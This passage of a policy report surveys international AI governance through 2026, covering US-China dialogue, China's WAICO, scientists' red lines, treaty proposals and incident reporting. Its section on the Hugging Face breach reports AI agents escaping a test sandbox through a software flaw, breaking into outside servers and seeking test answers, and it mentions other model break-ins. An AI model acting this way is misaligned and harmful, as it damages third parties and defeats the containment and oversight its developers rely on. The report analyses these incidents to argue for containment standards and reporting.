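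It is hard to tell how much further the agreement goes, because Bessent first referred to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions. The first would cover a drone choosing its own target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an offensive. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi calls for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" without mentioning weapons.

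Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act faster than an opponent. He said that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. That is a good reason to want a written agreement, since an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is barely "involved" in the decision.

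### China's safety association and revised framework

In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing universities and research bodies rather than a government testing team like Britain's. Foreign institutes can talk to the association, but it is less clear whom they would ask for access to an unreleased Chinese model.

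TC260 revised its framework that September. It added trustworthy use and the prevention of loss of control to its guiding principles, giving more prominence to loss of control, which had been at the bottom of the 2024 list of risks. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose report came partly from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, present the two versions of the framework and a 2025 Chinese action plan as a response to technological loss of control. They also criticize some countries for pursuing strategic advantage through export controls, and argue that this makes other countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety.

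### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

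The organisation's practical work appears to be mostly about development. The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) lists its activities as sharing experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. Countries that lack computing power and trained staff would welcome this work. The list does not include testing frontier models, setting risk thresholds or investigating incidents.

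The founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Indonesia and, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026), Brazil. Indonesia and Brazil had both agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, so not every member was choosing China's side over the West's. But The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the original 29 signatories. By November there were 38.

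China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to an Italian press report, La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, according to Klerk.ru, although that date may apply only to Russia.

WAICO held its first summit in Beijing. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran, which joined in August, asked for an AI ethics department and affordable access to computing power and models. Iran also condemned the military use of AI by the United States and Israel. If other members use WAICO for such criticism, Western governments will have even less reason to join.

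### The dialogue agreed in September 2026

The US and China resumed bilateral talks on AI through trade officials in September 2026, when they first discussed the subject within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though Xinhua used "artificial intelligence".

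On 10 November Bessent said the Americans expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to have a direct way of alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods would be useful even without trust, because each government could try the other's methods on its own models.

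The alert channel needs more work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that it is unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and entered a hospital network in Chengdu, Washington would have to decide whether to warn Beijing at the first suspicion or wait for proof. An early warning could reveal how capable an unreleased model is. Without an agreed threshold, each government can decide that an embarrassing incident is not serious enough to report.

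It is also unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting or was absorbed into the Shenzhen summit.

The dispute over chips continues, and the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, including on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Bessent said that keeping America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. The leaders still met, which suggests that contact on AI has become somewhat more resilient since Geneva, perhaps because it is now part of a trade relationship that both governments want to keep stable. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes a channel that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set up, and a serious trade dispute between the same officials could easily disrupt it.

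### A safety agenda or a bid for influence

Those who take China's safety agenda seriously can cite its documents. At Bletchley, China accepted the warning that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Less than a year later it wrote about AI seizing control from humans, and it then made preventing this a guiding principle. Chinese scientists have also signed joint warnings with Western colleagues. A government interested only in influence would not have needed to raise loss of control, since developing countries mostly ask for computing power, training and a say in the rules.

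The other reading relies more on China's actions. China announced the Initiative to Belt and Road countries, declined to back the testing agreement at Bletchley, and put the new organisation in Shanghai. At the opening of the conference there, Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times took as a rebuke to American policy. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he presents the organisation as China's answer to the call of the Global South.

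The Business Times argues that the organisation doesn't need formal authority to shape how the world uses AI. This is plausible, because a health ministry that trains its staff in Shanghai and builds its services on Chinese models will probably also find Chinese technical standards easier to adopt.

China's desire for influence does not show that its safety concerns are fake. The United States also wants the network of safety institutes to reflect its values, and few people take that as evidence that its testers don't care about biological weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai and called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. He also said that AI cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies, which is a fair complaint regardless of who benefits from it.

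On the evidence so far, China's concern about loss of control is probably sincere, but China has put far more diplomatic effort into gaining access to technology. Under the Initiative and the framework, other countries would lift restrictions and share technology, while China would do little that it was not already willing to do. There would be evidence of a stronger commitment if a Chinese developer gave a foreign institute an unreleased model to test, or if Beijing used the new channel to report an incident before anyone else discovered it.

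## Proposals from scientists and scholars for stronger international bodies

Senior American and Chinese scientists had signed two joint statements by May 2024, when officials from the two countries met in Geneva and issued none. The scientists met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yoshua Bengio founded in 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Because they could not commit their governments to anything, the scientists were free to ask for much more than governments had accepted. Meanwhile, scholars were working out what kind of international body could put such requests into practice.

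### Ditchley: registration, audits and shutdown

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, and the participants published their statement the day before the Bletchley summit. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from Russell's research centre, CHAI, gives the full text. The scientists wanted governments to require registration of all models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Independent auditors would check how safe a frontier model is and how well its developer protects it.

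Developers would also have to give the authorities predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. Repeated wrong predictions would show that a developer does not understand its own model.

The scientists also proposed red lines but did not specify them. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Shutting down every copy is feasible for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but not for an open model that people have already downloaded.

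### Beijing: five red lines

The scientists specified five red lines at their second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024. The table draws on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Red line | What no AI system should do | What a regulator would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or create equally capable systems, without explicit human approval and help | Whether one approval at the start of a project is enough |
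| Power seeking | Act to unduly increase its power and influence | What "unduly" means |
| Weapons | Substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction | How much help is substantial |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four | How to detect deception that works |

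The red line on cyberattacks covers what a system can do, even if it never does it. By that wording, OpenAI's Astra probably crossed the line in 2026, when it reached the Critical level for hacking in the company's own framework. No government had adopted a rule against releasing such a model. One could argue for drawing the line elsewhere, because defenders can use the same abilities.

To enforce the red lines, the scientists wanted each country to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their regulations met a global standard.

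The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence of commitment. The signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* are slightly better evidence, because they include the chief executive of Zhipu AI. Two months later, his company signed the Seoul commitments, but it had not published a safety framework by the deadline.

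### Venice: emergency plans, safety cases and verification

The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with how to enforce the red lines. The scientists made three proposals in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

Under emergency preparedness agreements, each country would have an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. The authorities would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, preparing contingency plans and setting tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a planned response.

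Under a safety assurance framework, developers would submit a safety case before deploying any model above an early-warning threshold, which a model would reach before crossing a red line. The case would have to include a quantitative analysis that could convince the scientific community. Auditors would get access to the developer's staff, systems and records, and monitoring would continue after release.

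The third proposal was that international funds should pay for independent research on safety and verification. Researchers would look for ways to check a developer's or a state's claims without exposing its secrets, for example through software audit trails or mechanisms built into AI chips.

The emergency agreements are the most practical of these proposals, because countries can prepare for an incident without agreeing on how likely it is. The safety case requirement is much more demanding. Bengio's interim report had concluded four months earlier that no known method gives strong assurances against harm from general-purpose AI, so on a strict reading, no developer could have deployed a model above the threshold. Some signatories might welcome that, but few governments with an AI industry would.

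In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang claimed that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference for policy. As a founder, he is not a neutral judge, but the Chinese framework from the same month does warn of AI copying itself and seeking power, both of which are on the Beijing list. The committee that wrote the framework may have found these ideas elsewhere.

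The scientists met again in Shanghai in 2025 and asked for red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate the work. At their London meeting in 2026, they warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

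The idea of red lines has also spread beyond the dialogues. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* describes a September 2025 appeal, signed by more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, that asked governments to have red lines in operation by the end of 2026. The signatories did not propose specific red lines. Transformer expected American opposition to prevent much progress, and governments have still not agreed on any.

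### Four possible institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four bodies that governments could create or adapt from existing ones. Contributors to the paper included Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two companies that such bodies would affect.

| Body | Job | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on | The climate panel (IPCC) | Little research to assess; political pressure |
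| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, possibly check compliance | The civil aviation and atomic energy agencies | Persuading states to join; keeping up with the technology |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which supplies vaccines | Useful models can also be dangerous; countries may lack the means to use them |
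| AI Safety Project | Give leading safety researchers computing power and models | CERN, the physics laboratory | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from companies |

Bengio's report and the UN panel now fill most of the role proposed for the Commission. Governments have created nothing like the Governance Organization, the only one of the proposed bodies that would set rules for developers.

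### Where the analogies break

A climate panel helps when governments dispute the facts. Anyone with the right instruments can measure ocean temperature, and thousands of researchers publish their results. But only the company that built a frontier model knows many of the most important facts about it. An AI panel has no right to inspect the model and has to rely largely on what the company publishes.

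The International Atomic Energy Agency deals with distrust between states by sending inspectors to measure nuclear material and compare the amount with what a country has declared. This works because a bomb needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce. A trained AI model is a set of files that someone can copy, so an inspector who finds the original in place still cannot tell whether copies exist elsewhere. The UN's advisory body also doubted that the agency's approach would suit AI.

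AI chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, because they are physical objects that come from a few suppliers. But counting chips shows only how much computing a country could do, not whether they are being used to train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions.

Aircraft cross borders, so countries need to trust one another's safety rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits how well governments supervise aviation. Engineers have well-established ways to test an aircraft, but Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's AI safety institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify an AI system as safe. Officials can also ground a foreign aircraft when it lands, whereas users can reach a foreign AI model over the internet.

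A joint laboratory such as CERN lets its members share the cost of equipment that few would buy alone. They can also easily inspect the work done there, because they run the laboratory. But private companies already pay for frontier AI, and a joint laboratory would give its members no information about the models those companies train elsewhere. It also could not publish as freely as CERN does, because research on how to defeat a model's safeguards, unlike a particle measurement, is useful to criminals.

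### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues developed the aviation model into a more detailed scheme. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions. It would audit each country's oversight of AI and leave individual companies to the national regulator. Participating states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to it.

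Suppose a country fails because its regulator lets developers skip safety tests. A carmaker there that uses a local model in its driving software could lose its foreign customers, even if it had done nothing wrong. The carmaker would have a strong reason to lobby its government for stricter rules, which companies rarely do.

In the basic version of the scheme, each country decides whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its law before it can get a certificate. This stops it from benefiting from certification while still trading freely with uncertified countries.

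The scheme's main advantage is that the auditors would mostly examine laws, staff and records, so states would not have to let foreigners see their companies' models. This makes the inspection easier to accept but less informative, because a regulator can keep excellent records and still miss a dangerous model. Customs officers would also struggle to find out which AI system helped design a part. And the scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid it by moving a project to its armed forces.

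The threat of lost trade would work best against small countries. If the United States failed its audit, other countries would have to give up a lot of American software and hardware, so most would probably find a reason to certify it anyway.

The scientists who met in Beijing also wanted market access to depend on an international audit. Their support is not fully independent, because Trager signed the Beijing statement. He and Ho also contributed to each other's papers.

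### A treaty that could stop a training run

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require the developer of any model above a compute threshold to accept audits of the model, its information security and the company's governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's, and a company plans a run of 10^26 on 20,000 chips. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and the company achieves 40% of that in practice:

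time = 10^26 / (20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

The run would cross the threshold after about two weeks, so the auditors would need to prepare before it started. They could test the partly trained model every month, check how well the company protected it, and ask who had the authority to stop the run. If the model began breaking into test networks in the third month and the company's security was poor, the institutes could order a pause until the company had fixed its security.

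A treaty that relies on capability tests would have to settle who bears the burden of proof when a result is ambiguous. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous capabilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer questions about biology well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Miotti and Wasil, who have also drafted a treaty, would require the developer to prove that the model is safe. After an ambiguous result, training could continue under Righetti's approach but would have to stop under theirs.

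The existing network of institutes is far from filling this role. China is not a member, and the EU is the only member with comparable power over developers.

### Cheaper training and hidden clusters

Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. Part of the savings comes from better algorithms, which need less computation to reach the same performance. A compute threshold in a treaty would therefore become outdated, as the EU's does.

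States could lower the threshold, and Miotti and Wasil suggest reviewing it at least once a year. But a lower threshold would apply to more developers. Few companies can spend $100 million on a training run, while many start-ups and some universities can spend $1 million, so the auditors would soon have far more work.

Lower thresholds are also easier to evade. Scholefield and colleagues compare the thresholds in several proposals, including Bilge's draft treaty and a plan by the campaign group PauseAI. The last column uses the same assumptions about chips as the example above.

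| Proposal | Threshold (operations) | Chips needed to reach it in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | 1 |
| Bilge | 10^23 | 100 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | 1,000 |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | 10,000 |

Ten thousand chips need a large building and about as much electricity as a small town, so a foreign intelligence agency has some chance of noticing them. A thousand would fit in an ordinary data centre and one would fit under a desk, so inspectors could not enforce a limit of 10^21 operations by looking for buildings.

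A state could also disclose a large cluster (a group of connected chips) but lie about its purpose. Sales records and electricity use would not expose the lie. The chip mechanisms that the Venice scientists mentioned might expose it if engineers can make them hard to tamper with, but they would not help with chips already in use. Ho and colleagues concede that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult.

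*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances until developers can proceed safely, while keeping today's safe applications available. Stricter treaties like this one increase the reward for cheating, because if everyone else stopped, a state with a hidden cluster could take the lead with much less computing power than it would need now.

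### Objections to stronger bodies

Many people think such bodies are premature because nobody has shown that AI could cause a global catastrophe. The strictest proposals are vulnerable to this objection. Bilge would prohibit all models trained with more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Meta used more than that to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which people have been able to download since 2024 without any known catastrophe. The objection is much weaker against registration and incident reporting, which cost little and would help show whether stricter rules are necessary.

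Others object that states could not verify a treaty. The scientists at Venice replied that trusted verification methods have allowed rival states to make agreements before. Those methods worked for nuclear weapons, but they relied on things that inspectors could count. A better reply is that verification does not have to be perfect. A government that wanted to hide a large cluster would have to keep its suppliers and engineers quiet for years, and might decide that the risk of exposure is too high. This deterrent works for very large training runs but hardly at all for small ones.

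American officials worry mostly about competition. According to Transformer, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan criticizes many international efforts for promoting "burdensome regulations" or coming under the influence of Chinese companies. Ho and colleagues argue that competition is a reason for international agreements, because the benefits of leading in AI discourage states from regulating on their own. An agreement that also restrained China would address much of the American concern, but only if the United States could verify that China was complying.

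The last objection is that a strong body could concentrate power. This applies most clearly to proposals for a joint laboratory with a monopoly. Bilge would reserve models above 10^23 operations for such a laboratory, and Miotti and Wasil would do so above 10^24. Supporters can reply that a few companies already control the most capable models and answer to no international body. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain who would stop the laboratory's most powerful members from using its models for themselves. Trager's scheme avoids this danger because it would not move development into a joint laboratory.

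### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for an international body with a narrower task. It would set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents. The scientists wanted frontier models to start out with no connection to outside networks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They wrote the letter after several models had escaped from poorly isolated test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

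According to Arab48, developers would have to report containment failures to the new body, which would later make them public. The scientists want both to improve models' behaviour and to build barriers that hold even if a model misbehaves.

Most of these ideas come from earlier proposals. The Ditchley scientists had asked governments to track incidents, and the Venice scientists had wanted national authorities to report them through an international body. Setting standards resembles the work of Ho's proposed Governance Organization. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the letter, compared the registry to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. He added that countries can share reports without adopting the same regulations.

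The scientists' proposal leaves out compute thresholds, trade restrictions and the power to stop a training run, which makes it easier to accept. Containment is also easier to inspect than most of what the earlier proposals covered, because checking whether a test computer has an internet connection is much easier than determining whether a model is dangerous. Containment will help less after release, because many customers want AI agents that work online. The signatories acknowledge this and ask for common practices for granting models outside access.

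Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. The signatories partly agree with him. They called some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Even if LeCun is right, containment standards are a sensible response, because they are meant to prevent engineering failures.

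The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said a few days before the letter that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. But under the Act, developers report incidents to the Commission, and governments outside the EU have no right to see those reports.

The registry and the planned alert channel between the United States and China both need a clear definition of a significant incident. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that AI incidents documented by the OECD's incident monitor rose from about 400 to more than 7,900 between 2019 and 2024, but most of these would not belong in a registry of containment failures.

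The letter has no legal force, and its signatories want to develop the body in consultation with governments. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already talked with his G7 counterparts in September about a related idea, a technology stability board that would evaluate models. The G7 could probably set up such a board faster than governments could set up a worldwide body, but the board would leave out China, where two of the four founders of the dialogues work.

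## What the initiatives have in common and where they differ

Many of the scientists' and scholars' proposals respond to gaps that governments had left by December 2024. The table compares the initiatives by function at that date, which makes the gaps easier to find.

| Function | What existed | How firm it was | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Bengio's interim report, with the full report almost finished | Governments supported the work but did not approve the findings | Access to unreleased models; a permanent home |
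| Common principles | OECD, UNESCO, G7, Bletchley, UN and Council of Europe texts | Soft law, apart from a treaty not yet in force | A way to tell whether a company follows them |
| Risk thresholds | Company frameworks; the EU's compute threshold | Each company set its own; the EU's rules did not yet apply | A common threshold for dangerous capabilities |
| Testing | The British and American institutes; a first joint test by the network | Voluntary agreements with developers | A right of access; power to delay a release |
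| Incident reporting | Clauses in the G7 code and a UN resolution; a duty in the AI Act | Guidance; the EU duty did not yet apply | A common definition; an international body to receive reports |
| Verification | Proposals from scientists | None | Almost everything |
| Enforcement | The AI Act; China's rules on public AI services | Law, but the EU's powers over frontier models were 20 months away | Any enforcement across borders |
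| Capacity building | A UN resolution, the Global Digital Compact and UNESCO's tools | Voluntary | Money |

Governments wrote common principles at least six times but never set up a way to verify compliance, probably because verification is harder to arrange. It requires trained inspectors and a government that lets them in, while a delegation can agree to a principle without changing anything at home.

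The AI safety institutes had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, even though no agreement gave them a right to see a model. Incident reporting had made less progress in practice. Several texts recommended it, but no international body was ready to receive a report.

### Membership, risks and money

Fewer countries generally joined the agreements that required more of them. All 193 UN members could take part in the General Assembly's resolutions. Twenty-eight countries and the EU joined the Bletchley Declaration, but only ten countries and the EU backed the agreement on testing a day later. By the end of 2024, no signatory had ratified the Council of Europe's treaty. The organisers chose whom to invite to the smaller groups, so these numbers do not prove that other countries would have refused to do more. China, however, did decline to back the testing agreement.

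The initiatives also differ in the risks they cover. The OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe started from people's rights, the Bletchley and Seoul governments from severe risks, and the UN resolutions mostly from development. The Bletchley and Seoul texts and the Chinese framework mention loss of control, but the first UN resolution and the treaty do not. More of the initiatives recognize biological risks. The G7, the Seoul ministers and the Chinese standards committee named biological weapons, and the Bletchley governments listed biotechnology among their main concerns.

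Taxpayers in a few countries paid for most of the technical work. Britain supported two of the eight functions in the table by funding the largest institute and providing the secretariat for Bengio's report. None of the agreements called for developers to help pay for the public bodies that test their models, whereas Britain's aviation regulator charges the companies it oversees.

### An unreleased model that helps with a biological weapon

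Biological weapons are a favourable test of what the initiatives could do together, because so many governments had named them as a risk. Suppose that in December 2024 a developer's own testers find that an unreleased general-purpose model gives untrained people serious help producing a dangerous pathogen.

| Initiative | Whom the developer had to tell | Who could test the claim | Who could stop the release |
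|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and UNESCO texts | Nobody | Nobody in particular | Nobody |
| White House commitments | Governments and others, by voluntary promise | Testers the company chose | The developer, which had not promised to |
| G7 code | Governments, researchers and other developers, as guidance | Testers the company chose | The developer |
| Bletchley agreement on testing | Nobody | Government institutes, if the developer agreed | The developer |
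| Seoul commitments | Trusted parties such as its home government, by voluntary promise | Outsiders, "as appropriate" | The developer, which had promised to |
| Network of institutes | Nobody | Individual members with their own access | Nobody |
| UN resolutions and Compact | Nobody | Nobody in particular | Nobody |
| Council of Europe treaty | Nobody, as it was not in force | Nobody | Nobody |
| AI Act | Nobody until August 2025 | The Commission, from August 2026 | The Commission, from August 2026 |
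| Chinese safety framework | Others in the industry, as guidance | Nobody in particular | Nobody |

In the United States, President Biden's executive order still imposed a legal duty to report for a few more weeks, but, as Scholefield and colleagues note, it applied only above 10^26 operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used little more than a third of that, so the developer of a model that size would not have had to report. If the developer was Anthropic or OpenAI, the American institute could have tested the claim under its agreements with them, with help from government biologists, but it could not have stopped the release. The US government might have found another way, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, but none of these initiatives provided one.

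In the EU, the AI Act was already law, but its duties on general-purpose models had not begun to apply. Even under the rules of late 2026, the finding would probably not count as a reportable incident. A serious incident must lead to actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, according to the Act's definition as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), and a test result has not harmed anyone. The AI Office would be more likely to learn of the finding from the developer's risk assessment, and could then keep the model off the European market.

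China had more regulatory power than the EU at the time, but only over services open to the public. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists China and the EU as the only jurisdictions that had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI covered public-facing services, so they probably would not have applied to a discovery in a laboratory. They would have mattered at launch, because providers of services that could influence public opinion had to complete a security assessment. China had no government testing team like Britain's to check the claim, and after the Geneva talks it had no channel for warning the United States.

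The outcome would therefore have depended mostly on the company. Anthropic had promised in its published framework to halt work on such a model, and it was already working with both institutes, so it would probably have told them and held the model back. Mistral AI had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework by the deadline, and it lets anyone download some of its models. Mistral might have been just as careful, but outsiders had no good way to predict that. If any developer had put the model online for download, no authority in the three jurisdictions could have recalled the copies.

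### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the reporting channels, many more of which existed by then. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block it. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the models ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours.

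| Date in 2026 | Event | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices models reaching the internet from their test environment | Internal |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | Internal |
| Weekend of 11 July | The agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is responsible | Public statement and a report to law enforcement |
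| 21 July | OpenAI says its models did it | Public statement |
| 23 July | The European Commission confirms that OpenAI has notified it | Direct contact |
| 28 July | OpenAI says it has told the software vendor about the flaw and is notifying the owners of other affected services | Ordinary security disclosure |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one | Public reports |

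The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days before OpenAI disclosed its involvement, Hugging Face, the victim, told the public that it had caught and contained the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face ten days after the intrusion, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI says its own security team also discovered the activity, so the public might have learned of it anyway. In the biological case, there would be no victim to alert the public.

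The Commission was better informed than the public. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed OpenAI's notification but would not describe it. A week later, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three other organisations, had both told them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission was about to gain enforcement powers, which may have encouraged the companies to notify it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI also said it had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities, without naming them.

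American state law probably did not require any of this. California gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass death or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They doubt that the breach met all these conditions. They also argue, with good reason, that it makes little sense to require proof of such conditions before a report, because officials often need the report to find out whether they hold.

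Whether EU law required a report is disputed. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Next Web points out that this duty begins once a model is on the market, and OpenAI says an internal research model that it never marketed did most of the work in the breach. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI did not describe it as a pre-release model, so the duty might apply because of its involvement. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future breaches may not be.

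Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who reads the Act more broadly. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but it considers the Act applicable once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This is sensible policy, because a break-in harms the victim whether or not the model was for sale, but it is less clear that the law provides for it. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

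Informal contact has not fully replaced formal reporting. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found that the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In September a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require reporting.

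The public reports of 26 August were detailed, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts OpenAI's at 37 pages and the independent one at 91. But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the escape in May and the alert in June. The public knows about those earlier events because OpenAI chose to include them. Axios put them in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They matter more for prevention than the attack itself because OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation in time.

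Disclosure also helped another company find problems it had missed. Apparently because of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found the three intrusions by its models. This is probably the best argument for an incident registry.

### A system built around the UN

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh make a detailed case for putting the UN at the centre, in their November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. They identify four challenges for any global framework:

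- AI develops unpredictably, and the world has no coordinated way to respond quickly
- countries differ greatly in their AI capacity and in what they want from governance
- many organisations share responsibility without clear accountability
- geopolitical rivalry and divided supply chains weaken the collective response

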